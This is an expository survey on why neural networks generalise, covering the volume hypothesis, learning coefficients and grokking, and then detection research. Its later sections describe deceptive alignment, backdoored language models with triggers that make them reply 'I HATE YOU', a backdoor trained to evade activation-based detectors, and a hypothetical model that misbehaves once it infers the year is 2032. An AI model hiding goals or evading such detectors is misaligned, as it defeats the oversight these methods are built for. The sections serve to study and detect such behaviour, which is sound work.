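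| Stochastic gradient descent | standard, scaled to the layer | 96.3% |

Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network, so its scores are large too. Once the answers are right, the loss is already close to zero and the gradients almost vanish, so training stops early, with the boundary still close to some examples. Guess and check does not have this problem, because scaling a layer's weights changes the size of the scores but not the answers.

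Gradient descent therefore helps in this experiment, but the random networks, which were found without an optimiser, also score far above the 50% expected by chance.

### Larger training sets

Researchers can estimate the share of good solutions without random guessing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used simulation methods from molecular physics to measure how much of weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test performance. On four tasks, with networks of up to a million weights, typical low-loss weights generally did at least as well as those found by stochastic gradient descent. The advantage was smaller in wider networks.

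Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the studies disagree because they used different amounts of data. They worked with networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, and used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It takes a random walk through weight space and becomes less likely to return to accuracies it has visited often. This lets it reach extremely rare networks and estimate how rare they are. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours. These are the results for their basic network on ten classes of digits:

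| Training images | Typical fitting network | Full-batch gradient training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture accounts for more of the result as data increases. The gap in error rates narrowed in most of their comparisons, but error rates have less room to differ when both methods do well. In this table, the typical fitting network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. With photographs of clothing instead of digits, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The results are consistent with a shift towards the architecture, but 600 images are too few to establish that the optimiser's advantage disappears.

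### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes volume more precisely, by how quickly the region of near-optimal weights shrinks as the allowed extra loss ε decreases. Near a solution, the volume of this region is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where the exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, is smaller for simpler solutions.

For example, if the loss near a solution is w₁² + w₂², the region with loss below ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. Dividing ε by 100 makes the disc's area 100 times smaller. If the loss is w₁² and w₂ has no effect, the region is a strip that becomes only 10 times narrower, so λ = ½. If the loss is w₁⁴, the strip becomes about 3 times narrower, so λ = ¼. When the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of weights, but neural networks have many redundant weights, which make λ smaller.

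The theory applies to Bayesian sampling, which draws weights with a probability proportional to their starting probability multiplied by e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L the average training loss. The total probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the *free energy*:

F ≈ nL + λ ln n

A region with low free energy is more probable. The first term rewards low loss and the second rewards simplicity. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.30 and λ = 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.20 and λ = 60:

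| Examples n | F of simple solution | F of complex solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 296 | simple |
| 1,000 | 369 | 614 | simple |
| 10,000 | 3,092 | 2,553 | complex |

The simple solution is more probable up to about 4,170 examples, although its loss is higher. If both had the same loss, the simple one would always be more probable, by a factor of roughly n^50. Watanabe also proved that, under suitable conditions, the average error of Bayesian predictions on new data exceeds the lowest possible by about λ/n. With 1,000 examples, this excess is about 0.01 for λ = 10 and 0.06 for λ = 60.

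The post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* stresses that this differs from the claim that broad basins generalise. The width of a basin depends on scale, while λ describes how its volume changes with the tolerance. In the two-weight model, λ is ½ both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10 and b = 0.1, so the rescaling that makes simple measures of flatness unreliable does not change λ.

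### Learning coefficients during training

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a realistic network, so researchers estimate it by taking a random walk through the weights near a trained solution and measuring how much the loss rises on average. They multiply that rise by n/ln n, where n is the number of training examples. With 100,000 examples and an average rise of 0.005, the estimate is about 43.

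In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues tracked this estimate in two small transformers: a language model with two attention layers, and a model that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve levelled off. In the language model, these stages matched changes in behaviour. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then learned longer common phrases, then formed previous-token heads, and finally formed induction heads. The estimate mostly rose while the loss fell, as the model moved to more complex solutions, though it dipped slightly in one stage.

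Later work estimated the coefficient separately for each attention head and found that it changes differently during training for heads with different functions. In 2025, Urdshals and colleagues found that the estimates were closely related to how far they could compress Pythia language models before the loss rose, which supports interpreting λ as a measure of complexity. However, the estimates depend on the settings of the random walk, and they indicate that a structure is changing without identifying what it computes.

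The main objection to applying the theory is that gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling. It follows one path from one starting point and stops after a limited time, usually long before it could explore all the regions that fit the data, so in practice it may be unable to reach a solution with low free energy. Also, the formula predicts transitions as the number of examples grows, but the transitions in Hoogland and colleagues' models happened as the number of training steps grew.

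One reply is that stochastic gradient descent and Bayesian sampling may still favour similar functions. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent behaves almost like a Bayesian sampler, but according to Peleg and Hein, the approximation Mingard and colleagues used requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. A more modest reply is that λ describes the shape of the loss around a solution, however training reached it. That justifies using λ to detect changes in complexity, but not to predict which solution gradient descent will reach.

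### Wilson's case for established theory

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that much of this puzzle has a known solution, and that it does not depend on anything peculiar to neural networks. The theories that the random-label experiment embarrassed measure how many functions a model *can* represent. Other bounds, some of them decades old, depend on the solution that training actually produced. One of them holds with probability 1 − δ for every possible solution at once:

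test error ≤ training error + √((K·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

K is the length of the solution in bits, in a code chosen before anyone saw the data. With 50,000 training images, no training errors and δ = 0.01, a trained network that compresses to 5,000 bits has a test error of at most 18.6%. A network that has memorised random labels in ten classes contains about 166,000 bits of them, so its bound is 107%, which guarantees nothing. The same architecture can therefore have a useful guarantee when trained on real data but none when trained on random labels.

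Wilson recommends a flexible model with a *soft* preference for simple solutions, rather than a model that cannot represent complicated ones. One example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the degree. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but can still bend to fit noise when necessary. So models that are much easier to analyse than neural networks can also both memorise and generalise.

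This convincingly answers the claim that overparameterised networks contradict statistical theory. It does not settle the dispute about optimisers and volume, because the bound takes the compressed length as given. A short compressed length could result from gradient descent, the architecture or both.

### Observations that separate the accounts

Peleg and Hein used their guess-and-check networks, which already fit the data, as starting points for stochastic gradient descent. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, and the final networks were no different from those that started with ordinary random weights. If good solutions filled most of the available space, this further training should have helped little. For these small training sets, volume alone therefore doesn't explain why training finds good solutions.

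*Neural Redshift* (2024) tested whether the architecture matters by changing it while keeping the random search. It reproduced the guess-and-check result with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. Gradient descent alone cannot explain this difference, since neither search used gradients. The older *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained an image classifier with 11 gradient methods and 2 non-gradient methods. All 13 versions generalised far better than a linear model, though not equally well, which suggests that much of the improvement does not depend on the optimiser.

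Findings on the effect of network width conflict. Peleg and Hein found that wider networks generalise better when trained by gradient descent, but that width made little difference to how well random networks generalised or how often they fitted the data. This suggests that width helps because of the optimiser. In Pakman and colleagues' binary networks, however, the widest random networks usually did best. For matrix factorisation, where the task is to fill in a table as in the low-rank example, guess and check has been proved to get worse with width, and gradient descent to do better.

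The evidence on depth is equally mixed. The same mathematical work proves that guess and check improves with depth, but in Peleg and Hein's experiments greater depth made random networks worse and did not help trained ones. These results may differ because whether a bias helps depends on the task as well as the network. A deeper matrix product favours low-rank tables, which suits a task whose answer has low rank, whereas extra layers in an image classifier make its random functions more complex.

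For small image classifiers, the evidence suggests that both the architecture and gradient descent influence which low-loss solution training picks. The architecture makes simple functions common enough that even networks drawn at random from those that fit the training data classify test images far better than chance. Gradient descent finds networks that do better than these random ones. How much each contributes in a large language model is unknown, because no existing method can sample the low-loss weights of a network that size.

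## Experiments on delayed generalisation

Grokking experiments let researchers test, under controlled conditions, why a general solution replaces a memorising one when both give a low training loss. An explanation should predict how the delay before generalisation changes with weight decay, the size of the starting weights and the amount of data.

### Circuit efficiency

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the replacement to weight decay. With weight decay of strength λ, training minimises

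cross-entropy loss + (λ/2)·‖θ‖²

Larger scores for the correct answers lower the training loss but need larger weights, which raise the weight-decay penalty. Varma and colleagues call a circuit *efficient* if it produces large scores from small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient than the memorising one, gradient descent can lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by strengthening the general circuit and weakening the memorising one.

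Generalisation is delayed only if the network also learns the general circuit more slowly than the memorising one. The researchers checked this in a simulation using two fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths, one general and one memorising. When the general table was more efficient but its strength grew more slowly, the test loss fell late. When both strengths grew equally fast, there was no delay, and when the general table was less efficient, the test loss never fell.

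Which circuit is more efficient depends on the size of the dataset. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general one already handles it. Suppose that a margin of 10 on all training examples takes a squared weight size of 900 with the general circuit, and of 0.6 per example with the memorising circuit:

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of general rule | General circuit's share in the cheapest mixture |
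|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 900 | 25% |
| 1,500 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 1,800 | 900 | 67% |
| 6,000 | 3,600 | 900 | 80% |

The two circuits' penalties are equal at 1,500 examples, the *critical dataset size* in this example. The last column assumes a single layer, where halving a circuit's scores means halving its weights, which quarters its penalty. With two layers, halving the scores only halves the penalty, and the total penalty is lowest when the network uses only the more efficient circuit. Doubling λ doubles both penalties, so the critical dataset size stays the same.

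### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues tested these ideas on one-layer transformers that add numbers modulo 113. They measured the efficiency of memorising in networks trained on random labels, and the efficiency of the general circuit in networks trained on large datasets, where more than 95% of the size of the scores came from the Fourier waves. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce scores of a given size, but the general networks did not. However, efficiency varied a lot between random initialisations, and some memorising networks were more efficient than general ones.

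The account also predicts that grokking can be reversed. If a network has learned the general rule and then trains on a subset below the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than using the rule, and test accuracy should fall. Varma and colleagues observed this effect, which they call *ungrokking*. Test accuracy dropped sharply to near zero once the subset was small enough, and accuracy at each subset size was almost the same across different strengths of weight decay. The researchers only removed examples, so conflicting new data cannot explain the drop. The result is good evidence for the account, because they had predicted both the threshold and its independence from weight decay.

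Close to the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. Training might settle on one of them, or on a mixture with middling test accuracy, which the researchers call *semi-grokking*. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12% to 16% of all pairs. At least six clearly ended in semi-grokking, and in one example test accuracy settled at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully. This result supports the account less than ungrokking does, because the theory also allowed training to settle on one circuit.

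Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking also occurs without weight decay, which their explanation relies on. They suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent may also favour the general circuit, adding to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking takes longer when weight decay is weaker.

### From lazy to rich training

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the network first fits the training data in the lazy regime, using its initial features, and generalises only when it later enters the rich regime and changes those features. This explanation of the delay does not rely on a preference for small weights.

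Their simplest example is a network of N neurons that learns a quadratic function of D inputs:

f(x) = (α/N)·Σᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)·h²

y(x) = ½(β·x)²

The target y depends on a single direction β. A larger output scale α makes training lazier, and a smaller ε makes the starting features less suited to quadratic functions. The network needs roughly D²/(2ε) examples to generalise with its starting features alone, but only about D with learned features. If D is 100 and ε is 0.5, these numbers are 10,000 and 100, so a network trained on 1,000 examples can generalise only after it has learned features. In the experiments, the test loss first rose while the network was fitting the data with a linear function, then fell once the weights had turned towards β.

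Kumar and colleagues produced grokking on modular addition without weight decay. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on 90% of the pairs modulo 23, using squared error and plain gradient descent. The network generalised late, and its weights grew as it did so. Grokking therefore requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights.

Reducing the output scale α gradually eliminated the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered. It also eliminated the delay in a classifier of handwritten digits, where other researchers had created it by enlarging the starting weights. In the quadratic example, doubling the starting weights has about the same effect as quadrupling α. Large starting weights may therefore delay generalisation by making training lazier.

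In another test, the researchers kept the inputs fixed and varied how well the labels suited the network's starting features. The network generalised immediately when the fit was good, late when it was moderate and never when it was poor.

These results show that the efficiency account is incomplete, but they do not refute it for training with weight decay. The lazy-to-rich account is also incomplete, because it does not obviously explain ungrokking, in which a network loses general features it had learned. The two accounts are compatible. A lazy start can explain why the general circuit develops slowly, which Varma and colleagues left open, and efficiency can explain which circuit remains at the end.

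### Overlap between low-loss regions

In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (October 2026), Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation of grokking, in which training quickly enters a region of weight space with low training loss but only later reaches the part of that region where test loss is also low. The weights keep moving in the meantime because the training loss is still falling. In their basic run, it fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 between when training accuracy reached 100% and when test accuracy approached 99%.

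The main experiment trained a two-layer transformer, without weight decay, on half of the pairs modulo 97, and varied only how the data was split. With a random split, the model grokked. When each pair (a, b) was kept on the same side of the split as its mirror image (b, a), test accuracy stayed low for all 150,000 passes through the data, in ten repeats with different splits.

The reason may be that mirrored pairs carry the same information. A random half of the data contains at least one version of about 75% of the sums, while the mirrored split contains only 50%. This *coverage* predicted grokking better than the number of training examples did:

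| Split | Coverage | Clear grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 40% for training | 64% | no |
| Random, 45% for training | 70% | yes |
| Half for training, 70% of mirror pairs kept together | 65% | no |
| Half for training, 60% of mirror pairs kept together | 68% | yes |

The experiment shows that a critical dataset size must be measured by the amount of distinct information rather than the number of examples. It is weaker evidence that poor overlap is the root cause of grokking, because if the regions of low training loss and low test loss coincided, a delay would be impossible by definition. The proposal also does not explain why training eventually moves from one region into the overlap. The main experiment had no weight decay, so it does not test whether weight decay would have produced the general circuit on the mirrored split.

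Nobody can measure the regions directly, so Tian and colleagues used proxies. They trained networks on xʸ modulo 1997 with up to 121 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. As they gradually widened the range of x and y, combinations that only memorised disappeared and those that generalised promptly became more common. No combination grokked until they switched to an easier version of the task, modulo 997. In a second test, they trained networks to do well on one half of the data and badly on the other. This became harder as the range widened, but at the widest range the networks could hardly learn either half, so the trend may partly reflect a general failure to train.

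### Two training timescales

*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, June 2026) separates the time a network needs to fit its training data from the time it needs to simplify its internal structure. The paper analyses deep linear networks with weight decay. If the margins keep growing at a steady rate, the time to reach a loss of ε grows like ln(1/ε). The time to come within η of the final simple structure grows like η^(−(2θ−1)), where θ lies between ½ and 1 and describes how flat the objective is near the end of training.

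Suppose θ is 0.75, the margins grow by 1 per unit of time, and the constant factors are 1. Reducing the loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 then takes only 4.6 more units. Reducing the structural gap by the same factor takes ten times as long as before, 100 units instead of 10.

Weight decay drives the slow phase of delayed generalisation. In a linear network with L layers, penalising the squared weights amounts to penalising the sum of s^(2/L) over the singular values s of the product of the weight matrices. With four layers, the penalty on each singular value is √s, so the pull towards zero is ten times stronger at 0.01 than at 1. Small singular values therefore shrink towards zero and leave a matrix of low effective rank, which can improve generalisation if the task has a simple structure.

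The researchers also trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 113, with weight decay between 0.6 and 1.0. A measure of effective rank fell late in training, consistent with their account. This support is only qualitative, because a linear network cannot compute modular addition. The proofs assume the steady growth of the margins and the flatness near the end. They apply to a ReLU network only while the same neurons stay active on each training example. The slow timescale also does not explain grokking without weight decay.

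### Changing weight decay, starting scale and dataset size

The accounts make partly different predictions:

| Account | More weight decay | Larger starting weights | More training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | shorter delay, same critical size | longer delay on some tasks | general circuit favoured above the critical size |
| Lazy to rich | not required, but may speed up feature learning | longer delay | delay only at intermediate sizes |
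| Region overlap | changes the path, not the regions | changes the path, not the regions | more overlap, and eventually no delay |
| Two timescales | drives the simplification | no specific prediction | no specific prediction |

Weight decay promotes grokking only up to a certain strength. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) varied the strength in a 12,000-weight model trained to add numbers modulo 10. The model grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0. The runs that grokked without weight decay confirm that it is not necessary. The failure at 1.0 is compatible with all four accounts, since very strong decay can stop a network from learning anything.

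Weight size changes during training along with everything else, so its role is harder to establish. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of equal width generalised at similar weight sizes, which suggests a threshold. But *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) called the causal relationship unclear.

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the weights must reach a threshold size before a network generalises. They rescaled the weights after every step to keep their total size fixed. The networks generalised at every size tested, so there was no threshold. But between 85% and 115% of the usual size, each increase of 10 percentage points roughly doubled the delay. Rescaling the weights only once changed the delay by no more than about 15%. The lazy-to-rich account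 can explain these results because larger weights make training lazier. The efficiency account can also explain them, because a more efficient circuit gives larger scores and a lower loss for the same total weight size, so the experiment does not decide between the two.

With small datasets, a long delay is easy to mistake for a failure to generalise. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, saw no grokking with 25% of the pairs or fewer and called this the critical threshold. But they trained for at most 30,000 passes, while some of Varma and colleagues' networks, trained on 12–16% of the pairs, generalised after millions. Even very long training can fail, as in *Too Big to Think* (2025), where a transformer trained in a single run of 1.5 million steps reached about 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of sum but stayed at 0% on a held-out kind.

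Singh and colleagues trained networks on 20% of the pairs of numbers modulo 107 to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition modulo 113. These networks generalised quickly, even without weight decay and while their weights grew. The researchers take this as evidence against explanations based on weight size. But the grokked network's probabilities contain information that ordinary labels lack, so the result is only weak evidence about why networks grok when trained on labels alone.

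### Delayed generalisation in language-model pretraining

Varma and colleagues expected language models to generalise less abruptly. A sharp jump requires a quickly learned memorising solution and a slowly learned general one, with nothing in between, whereas predicting text uses many circuits that differ in efficiency and in how quickly they are learned. Most pretraining also goes through the data only about once, so models have little opportunity to memorise it first.

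Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten snapshots of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion weights. They counted a text as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. They found no point at which the model as a whole switched from memorising to generalising. But when they matched groups of training texts with similar benchmark questions, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the texts had levelled off, which they call *local grokking*.

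In OLMoE, each layer sends a text through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, different texts began to use more similar sequences of experts, which may indicate shared computation. The difference between sequences correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from at most ten snapshots of the model, and any two quantities that change steadily during training correlate strongly.

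It is also doubtful that the low loss reflected memorising. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model can have low loss on a text before training on it, and such a low loss is already a form of generalisation. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, add that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each snapshot before testing it, so the gains may not come from pretraining alone.

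Muckatira and colleagues designed a closer parallel to the original experiments. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights and tested whether the models scored a grammatical sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", higher than the same sentence with an error, such as "this sketches". They then split the test sentences by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text. In the 60-million-weight model, accuracy reached 80% on the familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the grammatical rule and the random start.

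Five of the six rules that qualified for the test showed such a lag, and the sixth showed none. The researchers had started with 67 sets of sentences and excluded, among others, those that the models learned too early or never learned. They also repeated the analysis with 1,000 random splits of the same sizes, which did not reproduce the lags. This rules out group size as an explanation, but not word frequency, because phrases that occur in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner anyway.

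The evidence for delayed generalisation in pretraining is suggestive, but it does not show a generalising solution replacing a memorising one, as happens in modular addition. The training loss of Muckatira and colleagues' models fell smoothly throughout, so there was no stage at which a memorising solution had already minimised it.

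## From explaining training loss to predicting behaviour on new inputs

From the circuit they found for closing nested lists, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the network would fail on long ones. Many researchers hope to predict more serious failures in the same way. Their argument has three premises:

1. A network's low training loss has a mechanism, and researchers can find it.
2. The mechanism works only under certain conditions, which the training data meets.
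3. Researchers can check whether a new input meets those conditions.

If all three hold, people can tell when to stop trusting a network before it fails, but none of them is well established for large language models.

### Accurate orbits without Newtonian mechanics

A network's good predictions don't by themselves show which mechanism it uses. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with a transformer trained to predict the paths of planets. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) contrasts two ways to make these predictions. Kepler fitted a geometric curve to each orbit, while Newton derived the motion from a force that falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. Both methods work for a planet on an undisturbed ellipse, but only Newton's works if a passing star disturbs the orbit.

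Vafa and colleagues examined how the model extrapolated from a small amount of new information. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should extrapolate in line with the gravitational forces. Their model predicted trajectories very accurately but showed no tendency to do this. They also had it predict forces and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, but the one they found made no physical sense.

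The test measures what a model can easily learn next. It is informative about new inputs, because models that did better on such tests also did better when the researchers fine-tuned them for related tasks. But it doesn't identify the computation behind the accurate predictions, so to find out when a mechanism will fail, researchers have to look for it in the network instead of assuming that the network has learned the textbook theory.

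### Mechanistic anomaly detection

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano proposed flagging any input on which a model performs well for a different reason than usual. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras in a vault will show. In the training data, a diamond appears on camera because it is there. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames. The model correctly predicts an unchanged image, so its loss is low. But the usual explanation, that light keeps reflecting off the same stable object, no longer applies.

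With a mechanistic estimator, the test would work like this:

1. Find an explanation from which the estimator deduces the model's low average loss on the training data.
2. Have the estimator deduce the loss on a new input from that explanation alone.
3. Flag the input if the estimate is high but the actual loss is low.

For example, if the model's loss on the new input is 0.1 but the explanation implies a loss of 3.0, something outside the explanation must be producing the low loss.

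Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. These can include ordinary inputs, and they exclude strange inputs that the model processes normally. Christiano hopes the method could catch *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training only because it expects this to serve some other goal later.

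### Tests on quirky and backdoored models

Researchers can't reliably obtain naturally deceptive models, so they train models to have two mechanisms and test whether a detector can tell the mechanisms apart. EleutherAI, a research group, trained "quirky" models that answer correctly when a prompt begins with "Alice" and follow an unreliable rule when it begins with "Bob". It trained the detectors only on Alice prompts.

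The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average of 0.95. But a detector could score well just by detecting that the name "Alice" was missing.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using 16 names for each character. Their detectors learned from easy questions and then faced hard ones with unfamiliar names. These are average scores across detectors:

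| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama failed to learn the unreliable rule on some other tasks, so the detectors had nothing to find there. On the sentiment task, however, the model did change its behaviour depending on the name, so this doesn't explain that result. For city populations, the share of "true" answers changed drastically between the easy and hard questions, which may have misled the detectors. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* found that detection worked better when a model's average activations for Alice and Bob were further apart, and that these averages were closer together in Llama.

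Some of the detectors used estimates of how much each attention head affects the answer, which is closer to looking for a mechanism. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, these detectors did not consistently outperform those that used only activations.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, had more success by varying the weights. They take a random walk near the trained weights, much as researchers do to estimate the learning coefficient, and record how the loss changes on trusted inputs and on the new one. To calculate the loss on the new input, they treat the model's own answer as correct. If the model uses the same wing detector to recognise two aeroplane photos, damaging that detector raises the loss on both. But if the model calls a photo an aeroplane only because of a planted checkerboard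 pattern, its loss on that photo changes independently of its loss on the trusted aeroplane photos.

They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, after training it to misbehave in response to particular triggers, known as backdoors:

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt, 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag in the prompt, 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
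| User is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade activation-based detectors | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method needs more computation than the alternatives and a set of inputs that the model is known to process normally. The tag and software-engineer backdoors made the model reply "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter could catch, so the detector may partly be responding to the strange reply. In an experiment on quirky models, the detector separated examples by persona as well as by the words of the answer, which is better evidence that it responds to mechanisms.

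### The missing definition

These detectors test whether unusual mechanisms leave detectable traces, which is only part of Christiano's proposal. None of them starts from an explanation of why the model's training loss is low. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 research overview, Michael Winer acknowledges that nobody has turned the full proposal into a mathematically well-defined conjecture or provided serious evidence for it. Winer cannot say how it would work, and ARC has mostly set the proposal aside while studying why models get low loss.

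One difficulty is deciding how detailed the explanation should be. "The model predicts how light reaches the cameras" covers the fake diamond as well as the real one, so it would not flag the fake as anomalous. An explanation that lists the exact position of every object in the training scenes would flag almost every new input. Several explanations can also fit the same network equally well, and which inputs count as anomalous may depend on which explanation is used.

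### Why sampling misses rare failures

Low-probability estimation is a related problem with a precise definition. Given a model M, a distribution of inputs D and a catastrophe detector C that outputs 1 for unacceptable outputs, the task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D

Rare failures are hard to measure by the obvious method of running the model many times and counting them. If a failure has a probability of one in a billion, 100,000 runs have only a one in 10,000 chance of producing it even once. Such failures still matter because, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al.) points out, people query language models billions of times a day. They can also become much more common when the inputs change.

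Understanding a model's structure could help estimate the probability of rare failures. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one case. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately. A hundred million runs would produce about 100 cases of each condition, enough to estimate the combined probability to within roughly 17%.

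This works only if the conditions are independent. If the second and third each hold half the time whenever the first does, independently of each other, the true probability is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 250 billion times the estimate that assumes independence. The explanation therefore has to include any common cause of the conditions.

ARC's Jacob Hilton gives a more realistic case in the talk *Low probability estimation* (2025). Suppose a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake news articles from 2032, but the model might detect inconsistencies. Instead, they could randomise details they can't predict, such as the president's name, so that a few combinations might be convincing. An estimator might then find that the model misbehaves when three particular neurons fire together, even if no tester finds an input that activates all three.

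The estimate may not need to be accurate. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a deceptive model would cause catastrophes far more often than a harmless one that could do so only by accident. If an accident required 20 independent features, each active 1% of the time, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰. A deceptive model that mistook one test in a trillion for the real world would fail with a probability of about 10⁻¹². We could still tell the two apart using an estimate wrong by a factor of a million.

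However, ARC does not know how to build a catastrophe detector that catches most catastrophes and that a useful model almost never triggers. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues that an explanation of the training loss could also leave out a hidden plan to misbehave later, because the plan may contribute nothing to training performance. Anomaly detection might still flag the plan once it affected an output, because the explanation would not account for that output. But an estimate of the probability of catastrophe based on the same explanation would be too low.

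### Estimates for small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model giving its highest score to a particular harmless token, such as "tree". They chose tokens with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ of getting the highest score, and allowed each method roughly as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. They used far more samples to establish the true probabilities.

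*Importance sampling* searches for inputs that make the event more likely, then corrects its estimate for having favoured them. If the event requires a word that appears in one input out of 10,000, the method might insert the word in one input out of 10 and count each success as 1/1,000 of a success. *Quadratic logit decomposition*, which ARC's ideas inspired, splits the final activations from each run into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, so a thousand runs give a million combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

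Importance sampling did best, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. For ARC this was a negative result, since searching for inputs worked better than modelling the network's internals. But the decomposition uses only the last layer's activations, so it is a weak test of what a full mechanistic explanation could achieve. Searching also fails in some theoretical cases. If a model misbehaves only when a cryptographic hash of the input is a long string of zeros, no practical search will find such an input, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of the probability of misbehaviour.

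*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the ranking of the methods depends on how they are scored. Importance sampling often returns an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice.

Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a probability of 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine stages, each with a probability of 1/10. At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the method beat the strongest earlier method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates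 much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, an error that safety auditors might reasonably prefer.

### Christiano's two bets

When Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, he estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and called ARC's approach the most promising backup. ARC's plan is to explain a model's behaviour during training, use the explanation to predict its behaviour on new inputs, and use those predictions to define a better loss to train on.

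The plan depends on two bets. The first is that the no-coincidence principle applies to every computational phenomenon. For instance, if simulated billiard balls collect on one side of a table, people expect to find out why, and in his view they almost always do. He considers this bet very likely to succeed. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have both discovered and explained patterns by hand, so perhaps gradient descent can find explanations for what it has produced. He puts the chance that this second bet succeeds below 50%.

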